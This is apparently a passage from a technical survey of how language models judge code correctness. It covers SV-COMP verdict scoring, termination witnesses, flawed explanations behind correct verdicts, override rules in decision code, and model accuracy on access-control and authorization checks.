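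Under these rules, an answer is worth giving only if it has more than a 94% chance of being right, whether the answer is "safe" or "unsafe". Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 99.7% of the cases where it called a program safe, but in only 78% of those where it called one unsafe. If it had answered "unknown" instead of "unsafe" every time, it would have scored 2,204, but it would have reported no violations. Claude Opus 4.7's results in the benchmark of Bayer and colleagues look much better, but under the same rules they convert to about 14 points out of a possible 750, because about 20 missed violations lose it 640 points.

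Li and Song define the positive class inconsistently. They write that it stands for programs that satisfy the property, which would make Claude Sonnet 4.6's 354 false alarms missed violations. But their scoring treats a violation as positive, since it deducts 32 points for a false negative, and so does their discussion of how many bugs each model found. The table above follows the scoring.

### Why the errors point in opposite directions

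The 14 models that Bayer and colleagues tested missed seven violations for every false alarm, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 in NLForge raised almost ninety false alarms for every violation it missed. Both sets of programs come from SV-COMP, and neither has a large enough imbalance between safe and unsafe programs to explain the difference. The cause could be the choice of model, the wording of the prompt or NLForge's practice of checking one function at a time.

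Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned heavily towards "unsafe" even when it saw the whole program. Li and Song gave the models whole programs on a slightly smaller set of about 2,500 tasks, and Sonnet raised 267 false alarms and missed 18 violations, compared with 307 and 6 when it checked each function separately. Separate checking can cause false alarms because a model that sees a function without its callers may flag inputs that the callers never send. False alarms did rise with separate checking on data structures, from 110 to 206, but they fell on simple synthetic tests, from 153 to 96.

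Whole-program results also depend heavily on the model. On the same task, Qwen3.5-27B erred the other way, with 218 missed violations and 106 false alarms. Checking functions separately did reverse this model's lean, to 97 missed violations and 277 false alarms. In the other benchmark, GPT-OSS 120B was also an exception. It was about equally accurate on both halves overall, and on termination it caught every endless program but misjudged almost a quarter of those that end. The lean towards "safe" that Bayer and colleagues found therefore applies to many of the models they chose, especially the weaker ones, but not to language models in general.

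The prompts also differ in ways that probably matter. Bayer and colleagues told the models to assume that memory requests always succeed, to ignore reads of uninitialised memory and to report only violations of the named property. NLForge prompts the model to list issues, which can include the use of uninitialised data, and to record whether a memory request may fail. A model with those instructions could easily report a program for not checking whether it got the memory, which would not count as a violation under Bayer and colleagues' assumptions. Li and Song do not sort their false alarms by cause, so the number that arose this way is unknown. Neither group tried both styles of prompt on one model, which would settle the question easily.

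A newer model also leaned towards "unsafe" in August 2026. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, 206 small Python programs, each with a condition that its result should satisfy. Of these, 103 were correct solutions to programming exercises and 103 were faulty ones. Judging by reading alone, the model accepted only 2 of the faulty programs but rejected 56 of the correct ones.

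Some of those rejections may have been reasonable. One of the "correct" programs converts a number to binary and puts the letters "db" on either side. The exercise never said that the number had to be positive, and for −3 the program returns "dbb11db", which breaks the condition that only zeros and ones may stand between the markers. When Lahiri used a formal tool on the same programs, it refuted six of the correct ones. All six counterexamples used inputs that the exercises had not excluded, and all were real violations of the condition as written. Lahiri did give the model the stated input assumptions. However, he does not analyse the 56 rejections one by one, so the share caused by missing assumptions is unknown.

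Decision code often doesn't state which inputs are permitted. If a sensor can never report more than 75 degrees, the heater's override at 81 is harmless, and a model that reports it has raised a false alarm. But the source code alone doesn't show whether the sensor has that limit. SV-COMP avoids this problem by marking every input and its type in the program, so a model's false-alarm rate there may be a poor guide to its rate on an ordinary repository.

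### Faults in real code

In 2026 AI systems found large numbers of faults in widely used software. In September, TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reported that maintainers could barely keep up. The largest figures come from systems that do more than read code. OpenAI reported that a specialised model validated and patched 948 security flaws in the Linux kernel in a single run, for about $1.2 million in computing charges. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) group this run with agents that use tools and verify their own findings. The run's total does not show how many flaws the model would have found by reading the code alone, or how many suspected flaws it discarded.

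De Wachter and colleagues tested the reading step of their system separately. A model with about 4 billion parameters scored each function without writing any explanation. It scored a random vulnerable function higher than a random harmless one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they compared vulnerable functions with repaired versions, the figure fell to 56%. In one pair, the repair changed a single index in a loop condition, and the score moved from 0.307 to 0.294. The score apparently depended on whether the code was of a risky kind, and barely on whether that particular code was wrong.

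The system as a whole still confirmed 187 memory-safety flaws in a search of more than 4,000 projects. It used the scores mainly to decide what to examine first, although parts of the search discarded functions that scored very low on whether they handle untrusted data. People and stronger models then investigated, and a finding counted only after someone had made the program crash. Because the 187 findings came from all these steps combined, the evidence about reading code alone is the 73% and 56% figures.

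The best recent test of a strong model is in *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution* (Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues, November 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 inspected 1,429 files from 11 popular Python web applications. Separate agents searched each file for logic errors, edge cases, damage to data and poor error handling, and a sceptical agent filtered their reports. Only after this inspection did the researchers test 1,126 of the functions reported to have bugs, and they reproduced a bug in 1,086 of them (96%). The total for inspection was 1,824 functions, which includes another 738 in which a second method had also found a bug.

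Developers would not fix every bug that can be reproduced. One of the researchers rated a random sample of 50 bugs found by inspection, without knowing which method had found them, and judged 70% to be real. Most of the others were intended behaviour or could not occur in practice, often because the user interface blocks the input. As with Lahiri's exercises, the model could trace what the code does but did not always identify which inputs mattered.

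In the second method, the same model wrote a contract for each function, stating what the function should accept and return. CrossHair, a symbolic execution tool for Python, then searched for inputs that break the contract. This method found 1,050 bugs, of which inspection had missed 312. So inspection found at most 85% of the functions now known to contain a bug, and the number of other functions with bugs is unknown.

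The model noticed 239 of the 312 bugs while writing contracts, which is also a form of reading, and CrossHair found the other 73 through symbolic execution. Stating what a function should do apparently led the model to faults that it had overlooked when searching for bugs directly. The model missed 45 bugs both when searching directly and when writing contracts. Almost all of these involve an unusual input that passes every check and then makes a later line fail, such as an empty list where the code expects a number, or a password longer than the 100 characters that a library accepts. This resembles the most common failure in the benchmark of Bayer and colleagues, where models also overlooked the input that triggers the fault. Granberry and colleagues used a much newer model, so the weakness persists, although it now affects a smaller share of the bugs.

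Weaker models can do much worse. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) reports that agents built on open-source models had "disastrously low" accuracy when they searched Python projects for vulnerabilities, and that every model also flagged some harmless code.

Maintainers of the Linux kernel have argued over the same problem with Sashiko, a system built by Google's AI and infrastructure team that reviews proposed changes to the kernel. *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (Gushchin and Brewer, 2026) presents it as a way to help maintainers catch bugs. The project tested Sashiko, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 past changes that later needed a fix. It reports that Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs, and that human reviewers had let all of them through. The project estimates that false alarms fall within a 20% range,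 based only on limited manual checks.

Some kernel developers find the tool noisier than that. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) reports that Andrew Morton, who wants to make it mandatory for memory-management changes, cites a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes objects that this is the share of reviews that contain a real bug, and that a review can make several comments. If each review made three comments and 60% of reviews contained exactly one correct comment, only one comment in five would be right, and a maintainer would have to check all of them.

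## Correct verdicts with missing or invalid reasons

A correct verdict can come with an explanation that misleads developers. In an example from *Beyond True or False* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed a C function that reads past the end of a buffer because of a call to `strncpy`, which copies text. The model correctly labelled the function vulnerable, but it attributed the vulnerability to a different call, `sprintf`, and described the faulty `strncpy` call as good practice. A developer who followed this explanation would probably change the wrong line and leave the bug in place. A benchmark that scores only verdicts would still count the answer as correct.

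When there are only two possible answers, a model can also be right by luck or because it flags any code that looks risky. *DREA* (2026) uses the term "Lucky Hit Rate" for correct labels with incorrect reasoning. Its standard is strict, since an explanation counts as incorrect even if it describes a plausible vulnerability other than the documented one.

### What makes a counterexample checkable

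A counterexample lets someone check an "unsafe" verdict without trusting the model, but only if it is complete. Under *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), a standard format for verification tasks, a counterexample must describe a single path through the program and specify every choice the code leaves open, so that a checker can replay the execution. The values 81, on and off are enough for the heater, but in larger programs a convincing description is often incomplete.

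*Neuroforger* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2026) studies such a case in a smart contract, a program that holds and transfers money on a blockchain. The contract acts as a bank and records each customer's credit. The property is that a withdrawal leaves every other customer's credit unchanged. This can fail even though the withdrawal function itself changes only the caller's entry, because paying out the money also runs the caller's own code, which can make a second account deposit money before the withdrawal has finished.

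GPT-5 found this violation and explained it correctly, but its explanation left parts of the attacking code unspecified, and nobody could be sure the steps would work without trying them. Bartoletti and Lipparini therefore had GPT-5 write its counterexamples as executable tests, with up to three corrections. Across variants of the same contract, it produced a working test for 48 of 52 violations, 40 of them at the first attempt. The property held in another 57 cases. In 11 of these, GPT-5 first proposed a counterexample and gave it up only after its test failed, so running the tests prevented false alarms.

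The model's part can be even smaller. In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026), the model proposes only concrete values that might show that a compiler has changed what a program does. Conventional software turns these values into a proof, which the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects.

### Verdicts and witnesses on 2,328 programs

In January 2026 Sultan and colleagues compared the accuracy of models' verdicts with the validity of their evidence on 2,328 termination tasks from SV-COMP. About two thirds of the programs end on every input, and the rest can run forever. A model that judged that a program could run forever had to supply a witness, the graph with a cycle described earlier. The formal tool UAutomizer then checked whether the program could enter that cycle and stay in it.

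The study used the SV-COMP points described earlier, but a correct "runs forever" earned its 1 point only if it came with a valid witness. A correct "terminates" earned 2 points without any proof.

Because errors are penalized so heavily, Sultan and colleagues also combined ten sampled answers by vote. They ignored any "unknown" answers and accepted a verdict only if all the remaining answers agreed. Otherwise they recorded "unknown".

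| Model | Score with one answer | Score with the vote | Correct "runs forever" verdicts with a valid witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 40.7% |
| CWM (Meta) | 1,491 | 3,129 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 27.3% |

The best formal tools in the 2025 competition scored 3,685 (PROTON), 3,334 (UAutomizer) and 2,219 (AProVE). With the vote, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored below PROTON but above UAutomizer. The vote helps by withholding doubtful answers (3% of programs with GPT-5 and 23% with Qwen3-32B), but it can't catch an error that a model makes every time.

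These scores depend very little on the witnesses. The maximum is 4,079, and the scoring formula implies that about 3,500 of those points come from correct "terminates" verdicts. A model with every verdict right and no valid witnesses would still have beaten UAutomizer. GPT-5 recognised about 98% of the endless programs but supplied a valid witness for only 41% of them.

### A formula instead of a graph

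Sultan and colleagues suspected that the graph format was part of the problem, so they tried a simpler kind of evidence. A *divergence precondition* is a logical formula that describes exactly the inputs on which a program never ends. One of their programs reads a number `i` and then runs this loop:

```
while (i < 0) {
    if (i != -5) {
        i = i + 1;
    }
}
```

`i` reaches −5 and stays there if it starts at −5 or lower. If it starts at −4, it climbs to 0 and the loop ends. The precondition is therefore i ≤ −5.

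CWM gave this formula correctly, but one of its graphs for the same program was invalid because the cycle passed through the line that adds 1 to `i`. The program skips that line once `i` is −5, so the cycle can't repeat forever. In a valid graph, the cycle skips the addition and leaves `i` unchanged. CWM produced such a graph in another attempt.

The main comparison used 40 short programs with at most two inputs. People wrote the correct formulas, and a constraint solver checked whether each model's formula was equivalent. The prompt for the formula stated that the program could run forever, so the models only had to work out which inputs made it do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 87% of the time with formulas and 80% with graphs, compared with 82% and 75% for CWM and 85% and 77% for Qwen3-32B. On another 40 programs with products and squares, Claude Sonnet 4.5's formulas were right 77% of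 the time. Most of its wrong formulas there left out a condition that the program checks before the loop, or covered only some of the inputs that make the program run forever.

A formula can also be harder to get right than a graph, because it must cover every input that makes the program run forever. Another program loops while `i` is between −5 and 5, and moves `i` one step closer to 0 each time. All 11 starting values in that range reach 0, where the program loops forever. CWM's formula was i = 0, which Sultan and colleagues counted as wrong, although the program does run forever from that value. CWM's graph for the same program was valid, because a witness graph only has to show one endless execution.

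### Lack of understanding or trouble with the format?

An invalid witness could mean that the model had not identified why the program runs forever, or that it had but could not express the reason in the required form. Simple formatting errors explain very few of the invalid witnesses, since GPT-5 made none and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made them in about 5% of cases. CWM's invalid graph shows a subtler difficulty, in that the model could state when the loop was endless but attached the cycle to the wrong line.

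That difficulty doesn't seem to explain most failures, though. On the short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only 7 points by switching from graphs to formulas. The same graph format worked 80% of the time on those programs but only about 41% on the full collection, so this larger drop probably comes from the programs themselves. When GPT-5 gave a correct verdict with an unconfirmed witness, the program was on average more than twice as long as when its witness was valid.

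Some of the rejected witnesses may have been correct. SV-COMP accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, but Sultan and colleagues used only UAutomizer. A study of the opposite verdict shows how a correct proof can fail a check. In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (October 2026), Li, Hu and colleagues asked models to prove that loops end. The usual proof is a *ranking function*, a quantity that falls on every pass through the loop and cannot fall forever. For a loop that counts `n` down to 0, the ranking function is `n`.

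The test used 170 programs, each with a single loop that always ends. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash proved 140 of them from a single prompt without worked examples. With examples and up to five rounds of feedback from the checks, it proved 161, while GPT-5.5 proved 163 and Claude Opus 4.7 proved 160. In five of DeepSeek's nine failures, the checker could not confirm its proposals within 60 seconds, but it confirmed three of the five when given 600 seconds. Most of the 24 errors that the checks found were matters of form. Sixteen were omissions from the required statements, and only five arose when the tool tested whether the statements were true.

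The results for the bank contract are consistent with this. GPT-5 could write its counterexamples as ordinary code, and 40 of 52 worked on the first attempt. But the contract is only about 20 lines long, so the result could be due to the familiar format, the short program, or both.

The low rate of valid witnesses is therefore poor evidence that the models lacked understanding. Guessing can't explain GPT-5's verdicts, since it recognised nearly all the endless programs. It may have noticed a loop that never ends without working out how an execution reaches it, which a witness must also show. Sultan and colleagues did not sort the rejected witnesses by cause, so we don't know how often this happened. Whatever the cause, someone who needs to rely on the verdict still has to find the evidence themselves.

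### The air-freight question

Some properties of decision code have a proof that fits in a few lines. One is the air-freight question from code-logic-bench, which asks whether valuable and urgent cargo on an approved air route always activates emergency routing. It does, because the rule requires three of these four conditions and only the route cost is in doubt:

| Condition | Does it hold for this cargo? |
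|---|---|
| Value above 100,000 | Yes, the question states it |
| Deadline under 24 hours | Yes, the question states it |
| Route cost below 1,000 | Depends on the weather and the political situation |
| Route time below 72 hours | Yes, because air time is at most 8 × 3 = 24 hours |

Lin and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly. Grok Code Fast 1 answered no, arguing that a cost of exactly 1,000 would make the third condition false and leave only two true. It overlooked that every flight meets the fourth. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same mistake at first. It calculated that a flight through a storm in a war zone costs 500 × 3 × 4 = 6,000 and concluded that emergency routing could fail. Then it calculated a maximum flight time of 24 hours and reversed its answer. If it had been asked for only a verdict, it might have given the wrong one.

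Anyone could have exposed Grok's error by running the program on an expensive air route with the stated cargo, which would have turned emergency routing on. An unsupported "yes" would have been harder to judge. A model could reach it without noticing the 24-hour limit, perhaps because valuable and urgent cargo sounds like an emergency. A developer who knows the limit can also tell which later changes would matter. If the base time rose from 8 hours to 24, the longest flight would take 72 hours and no longer meet the fourth condition, so an expensive flight could leave emergency routing off.

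The models' mean verdict score across all 50 machines was 0.635. Because of the partial credit described earlier, anywhere from about 51% to 85% of the verdicts could have been correct, even if no answer received the half mark for being partly right.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the score with two serious errors. One is the wrong answer about the data-protection machine's privacy property, where the model misread how boundary conditions pass through the compliance checks. In the other, a model claimed that a driving system could violate a sensor-reliability property, even though ImandraX had proved that property too. Lin and colleagues warn that such errors can leave vulnerabilities undiscovered until an incident, but that risk comes from missed violations, and these two errors are false alarms.

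### Auditing the explanation

When a model gives neither a counterexample nor a proof, a reader can only examine its explanation. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (October 2026), Hu, Ahir and colleagues automated part of this examination with VERA, a system that audits explanations of memory and resource bugs in C and C++.

In one example, a function frees a cache entry and then reads the entry's name for a log message. A model correctly reported a use of freed memory but placed it too early. It relied on an outdated comment and assumed that a helper function had already freed the entry, when the helper only removes the entry from an index.

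VERA requires the model to fill in a structured record instead of writing free text. The record lists the relevant variables and operations, each change of state along each path (such as a pointer going from allocated to freed), a judgement on each type of bug, and the final verdict. VERA then looks for eight kinds of failure.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope error | The record omits a relevant pointer or invents one |
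| External assumption | The model infers what a function does from its name |
| State transition error | The record marks memory as freed when nothing has freed it |
| Alias error | The model overlooks that two pointers refer to the same memory |
| Incomplete trace | The record skips a step that frees memory |
| Fabricated path | The model relies on a branch that does not exist |
| Reliance on dead code | The model relies on a statement that can never run |
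| Inconsistent verdict | The record identifies a bug but calls the function safe |

Fixed rules do most of the checking. A language model looks for external assumptions and alias errors, and helps check the verdict. In tests with planted errors, the assumption and alias checks were unreliable, so Hu and colleagues left them out of their main results.

Researchers applied VERA to six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on pairs of functions from before and after a security fix. By VERA's rules, flaws were about as common in correct answers as in incorrect ones, so finding a flaw gave almost no indication of whether the verdict was right. The verdict was inconsistent with the rest of the record in 64% of correct answers and 59% of incorrect ones. Scope errors appeared in 51% of correct answers and 48% of incorrect ones, and state transition errors in 39% of both.

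The models also tended to repeat their mistakes on the repaired code. In about a third of the pairs, the record failed exactly the same checks for the vulnerable and the repaired function. All six models flagged the same 103 safe functions as vulnerable, whereas only 37 real vulnerabilities were missed by all six. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models react to patterns in the code and then construct a justification.

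The flaw rates should be read with some caution because VERA's standard is strict. It counts an omitted pointer as a scope error even if the verdict doesn't depend on it. Some of the 64% with inconsistencies may also reflect trouble with filling in the record, much as some invalid witnesses reflect trouble with the graph. When language models judged free-text explanations instead, they found inconsistent verdicts in at most 5%, though contradictions are harder to spot in free text.

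Hu and colleagues also had two security experts read free-text explanations from four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. They write in their abstract that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but they don't report this figure in their detailed results. The closest figure there is 61%, the share of claims that were false when Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as a known vulnerability. Unverifiable claims about code outside the excerpt appeared in 19% to 34% of all responses.

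The same audit also checked whether the four models identified the right type of bug, a result that doesn't depend on VERA's record. The models gave the right verdict on 46% to 60% of all the functions, vulnerable and repaired. Every vulnerable function used memory after freeing it, but the models identified this type of bug in only 3% to 16% of them.

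## Override rules and their exceptions

A model can read every temperature rule in the heater correctly and still wrongly call the controller safe. At 81 degrees with manual on and fault off, one rule gives OFF and another gives HEAT, so whether the controller is safe depends on which rule takes precedence. A reader has to work that out from the position of the rules, how the program exits each one, and sometimes code elsewhere in the project, because the information isn't in the conditions themselves.

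### Six forms of override

The heater uses the simplest form, a later assignment that replaces an earlier one. The table lists this and five other common forms, each with an example that would fit a heater.

| Form | Example | What a reader must track |
|---|---|---|
| Later assignment | The last rule sets HEAT after a temperature rule has set OFF | Every later write to the same variable, including writes inside other functions |
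| Early return | A branch returns HEAT before the program gets to the temperature rules | Which lines the program never reaches for these inputs |
| Guard clause | The first line returns OFF if the fault flag is on | Whether the guard really stops the function, and whether every path to the action goes through it |
| Priority order | Each rule has a number, and the matching rule with the highest number wins | All the rules that match, wherever they are in the file |
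| Exception handler | A sensor error sends the program to a block that sets HOLD | Which calls can fail, and what the program had already changed by then |
| Redefined name | The file defines its own `max()`, which replaces Python's | Where the language looks for a name first |

Position works in opposite ways for assignments and returns. When rules assign to a variable, the last matching rule wins, but when they return, the first one does. Suppose a version of the heater began like this:

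```
if fault:
    return "OFF"
if manual:
    return "HEAT"
```

With both flags on, it returns OFF. If the two rules set `mode` instead, and nothing changed it afterwards, the same inputs would give HEAT.

Exception handlers are harder to follow. In programming, an exception is an error that interrupts the program, and the handler is the code that runs next. Often nothing in a line of code shows that it can fail, so a reader has to know which functions may raise an error. In Python, a `finally` block runs whether or not an error occurred, and a `return` inside it replaces any value the function was already returning.

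An override can also have exceptions. For example, the heater's manual rule applies only when `not fault` is true. Each override or exception can reverse the outcome, so a reader who misses one may get the opposite answer.

### What the control-flow score covers

Code-logic-bench grades overrides as part of its control-flow score, the highest of its seven metrics. Lin and colleagues report a mean of 0.746 across the five models and 0.810 for GPT-5.2, the best of them. The score averages four aspects of an answer:

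- the precedence of conditions, such as "and" before "or"
- the branching structure, meaning whether the `if` statements form a chain or run independently
- early returns and guard clauses
- safety or exception logic that replaces normal operation

Each aspect counts as 1 if the answer gets it right and as 0.5 if it is partly right.

A model could score 0.75 by getting the first three aspects right every time and never identifying any override logic. The mean of 0.746 could therefore include no credit for the fourth aspect, or full credit if the other three averaged about 0.66. GPT-5.2's score is only slightly more informative, since it implies at least 24% of the available credit for override logic.

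Lin and colleagues write that complex override patterns and deeply nested conditions remain difficult for the models, but they give no separate figure for either. They also don't explain how graders should treat an aspect missing from an answer. For example, a model answering a counting question has little reason to discuss which rule overrides which.

### When can a flight be rejected?

One published question tests overrides directly. It asks whether the freight-transport machine can ever reject standard cargo that travels by air. The code has two separate conditions for rejection. A hurricane in a war zone stops every means of transport, while a hurricane in a region under sanctions stops only aircraft.

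ImandraX confirmed that standard air cargo has no other grounds for rejection. The machine would approve a flight through a hurricane in a region that was merely tense, or through a storm in a war zone. Common sense would suggest a different rule, for example rejecting flights in any hurricane or in any war zone.

All five models identified both combinations, which is reasonable evidence that they read the conditions rather than guessing from the subject matter. Lin and colleagues attribute the success to the conditions being explicit in the code and involving no numbers. The two overrides are also close together and have no exceptions of their own. The result shows that models from 2025 could find overrides in an easy case, but it comes from one question about one machine.

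### Two special rules that collide

Overrides are harder to judge when two of them interact, as in the London Stock Exchange order-expiry case described earlier. One of the exchange's rules lets an order that would expire during an auction still take part. The other, in Imandra's Python model, briefly extends the auction if market orders, which trade at whatever price is available, are left over at the scheduled close.

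ImandraX's counterexample starts at time 2699, with market orders left over and an extension of one tick. The order then expires on the same tick as the auction closes, which violates the stated property.

| Time | Order | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | Would expire now, but the protection rule moves its expiry to 2701 | Would close now, but the extension moves the close to 2701 |
| 2701 | Expires | Closes |

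Each rule works without the other. With no extension, the auction would close at 2700 and the order would expire one tick later, as intended. But the protection rule adds one tick to the *scheduled* close, which the extension leaves unchanged in the program's records. The program also checks orders before auctions on every tick, so the order expires just before the auction it was supposed to join.

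The stated property is too narrow. If the extension lasted two ticks, the same order would still expire at 2701, but the auction would close at 2702. The order would again miss the auction, which breaks the exchange's rule. The property would not cover this case because the two events would happen on different ticks. A simpler protection rule, that no order can expire while the auction is open, would prevent both faults.

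To find the collision by reading the code, a model would have to follow two adjusted times over two ticks and notice that they become equal. Lin and colleagues do not report giving this program to a language model without the formal tool, so the case provides no evidence on whether a model can do this. The case also does not show a fault in the exchange's own software, because Imandra extended the published specification.

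### Overrides outside the visible function

In the London case, both rules are at least in the same short program. The Django case that Ugare and Chandra reported in March 2026 involves an override that is nowhere near the lines under review. Two patches were meant to print the last two digits of a year before 1000. One contains this line:

```
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
```

Python's built-in `format()` would turn the year 476 into "0476", whose last two characters are "76". The other patch takes the remainder after dividing by 100, which is also 76. With an ordinary prompt, the agent went through this arithmetic and concluded that the patches were equivalent.

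But Python looks for a name inside the function first, then in the rest of the file, and only then in its built-in functions. Python therefore uses Django's own `format()`, defined on line 340 of the file, which crashes when it tries to read the day of the number 476. No `if` statement marks this override, and the arithmetic is correct for the built-in function the agent had in mind. The agent found Django's definition when a structured prompt made it look up the functions it relied on.

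Another of their cases comes from Mockito, a testing library for Java. Mockito keeps a table that records what each type variable stands for. When a type is defined in terms of itself, a later assignment overwrites a safe entry with one that points back to the same variable. The next lookup then loops until the program crashes.

An agent with an ordinary prompt and the failing test correctly described the endless lookup, but it put the fault in the lookup method. It missed the line in another method that replaced the safe entry. For most types, that line is harmless because it writes to a different entry. A reader therefore has to find the assignments and also work out when two names refer to the same variable.

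A model that overlooks an override can also report a problem that another part of the code handles. Ugare and Chandra asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether a program needed its check for an empty build directory. The model traced five functions, found a way for the directory to be empty, and concluded that the check was necessary. It had overlooked code further along that already raises an error in that case. The structured prompt did not prevent this mistake, and the long trace made the wrong answer look well supported.

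### Policies in which a denial wins

Access-control policies would be a good place to test overrides separately, because many have a simple, exact priority rule. In Cedar, a language for writing such policies, a request succeeds only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it, as Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) explain in *AutoCedar*. The order of the rules doesn't matter. A reader has to find every rule that matches a request and check whether any forbids it.

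Amazon's cloud service, AWS, uses the same principle. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) gives the example of a musician sharing files. One statement allows everyone to read everything. Another denies everyone access to everything except the songs and lyrics of one album. The denial overrides the permission wherever it applies, so the public can read only that album's songs and lyrics. A reader who stopped after the first statement would think all the files were public, and one who overlooked the exception would think none were.

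The same study tested language models on 587 AWS policies derived from 41 originals. For each policy, a model predicted the outcome of 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed. Reasoning models were right only 59.1% to 67.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Grok 3, a model from early 2025, did best.

Grok 3 did much better at a task that seems harder. It explained each policy in words and then wrote a new policy from that explanation alone, and 93.7% of the new policies were equivalent to the originals. It could apparently reproduce the rules accurately without working out how they applied to a particular request. The researchers do not report separate scores for requests where a denial overrides a permission, so the low scores could also come from other difficulties, such as matching file names against wildcards.

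A newer test, in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gave a very different result. It used 1,215 requests from the public examples of two policy systems, and the systems' own software determined the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, reasoned before answering and got 99.1% right, wrongly approving one request and wrongly denying ten. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning off, got 69.4% right and approved 261 of the 448 requests it should have denied.

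But only 34 of these requests use Cedar. The rest use OpenFGA, and the examples that Jing and colleagues discuss depend on whether a chain of relationships grants access. In the one request that Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved, a user who owned a document wanted to view the folder containing it. The model had to notice that no rule extended the permission from the document to the folder, which differs from finding a rule that takes permission away. The public examples may also have been in the models' training data. The 99.1% is therefore good evidence that a model can apply short policies, but weak evidence about how well it handles overrides.

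Several other studies examine how well models write or repair policies. These skills are related to finding faults by reading, but a model that writes a faulty rule might still recognise the fault in someone else's policy.

*AutoCedar* compares 200 policies with correct versions. When the model wrote policies directly from the requirements, 66.0% were equivalent to the correct ones. *CloudFix* (2025) reports on repairing 282 faulty AWS policies. An unaided language model fully repaired 48.2% of them when each repaired policy had to give the right answer on 10 sample requests. The figure fell to 22.3% with 30 requests and zero with 50.

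*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that when a model wrote policies from a single prompt, it got 62.5% of those meant to deny access wrong. It often wrote only `default allow := false`, which sets the answer for requests that no other rule allows. An active denial would block a request even when another rule allowed it. A reader could also mistake the default for a prohibition.

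### Firewalls and industrial interlocks

Firewalls usually settle conflicts between rules by comparing each piece of network traffic with a list of rules from top to bottom and applying the first one that matches. If the first rule blocks a whole office and the fifth allows one computer in that office, the fifth never takes effect. Network engineers call this *shadowing*.

Conflicting rules are common. *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025) reports that 37.7% of 11,088 rule lists on a university campus contained overlapping rules with conflicting actions, and 27% of those lists had more than 20 conflicts. Many of these overlaps are probably deliberate, since placing a narrow rule above a broad one is the usual way to write an exception. Flagging every overlap would therefore raise many false alarms.

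To know what a rule controls, a reader has to subtract everything that earlier rules match. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (2025) gives an example in which a new rule would block traffic between two data centres. Comparing rules two at a time finds a conflict with an existing rule further down the list. The conflict is not real, because the first rule in the list already blocks the same traffic and the lower rule never applies to it.

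Formal tools can solve this problem exactly because network addresses and ports have finitely many values. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) notes that formal analysis can detect shadowing and three related faults. There appears to be no published test of how well language models find shadowed rules by reading the list.

The evidence is just as thin for *interlocks*, which block dangerous actions in industrial equipment, such as closing a press while its safety gate is open. According to *Trace2ST* (2026), earlier work that applied language models to industrial controllers only generated code from requirements, then checked it with compilers and model checkers. *PLCWorld* (2026) also tests programs that models have written. It runs them in simulated plants on 100 tasks and counts safety violations separately from failures to finish the task.

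Research on finding faults in existing controller code relies on formal tools. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) deals with malicious code that activates only under a certain trigger condition, in effect a deliberately hidden override. The tool tries to prove that a program contains no such code and otherwise works out the trigger. This research does not show whether a language model could find a faulty interlock from the source code.

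### Access checks in web applications

The most useful evidence comes from web applications, where guard clauses are supposed to stop one user from reading or changing another user's data. Faults in these guards are hard to recognise automatically. Vatsa and colleagues point out in their work on Cedar that a memory error can be noticed when it crashes the program, but access to another user's records is a fault only if some policy forbids it.

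*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that looks correct but has no effect. A business-intelligence platform lets users delete their access tokens, which other programs use to log in. Before deleting a token, the code checks whether the caller may delete tokens belonging to a given owner, and stops with an error if not. But it fills in the caller as the owner instead of looking up who owns the token. The check therefore approves everyone, so any user who knows the identifier of someone else's token can delete it.

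When the researchers gave the relevant code to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and asked for authorization flaws, it reported none. When they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the useless check. A reader has to trace where the check's inputs come from to avoid this mistake, because the condition and the error after it both look normal.

Yang and colleagues then tested the same model on 69 pairs of functions, each pair from before and after a public security fix. In one condition, the model read an excerpt with the function and the code it calls. In two others, it ran inside a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, which could read the whole repository but not run or change anything. The percentages are averages over 35 repositories.

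| How the model read the code | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged | Pairs with both versions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpt only | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |
| Codex CLI | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |

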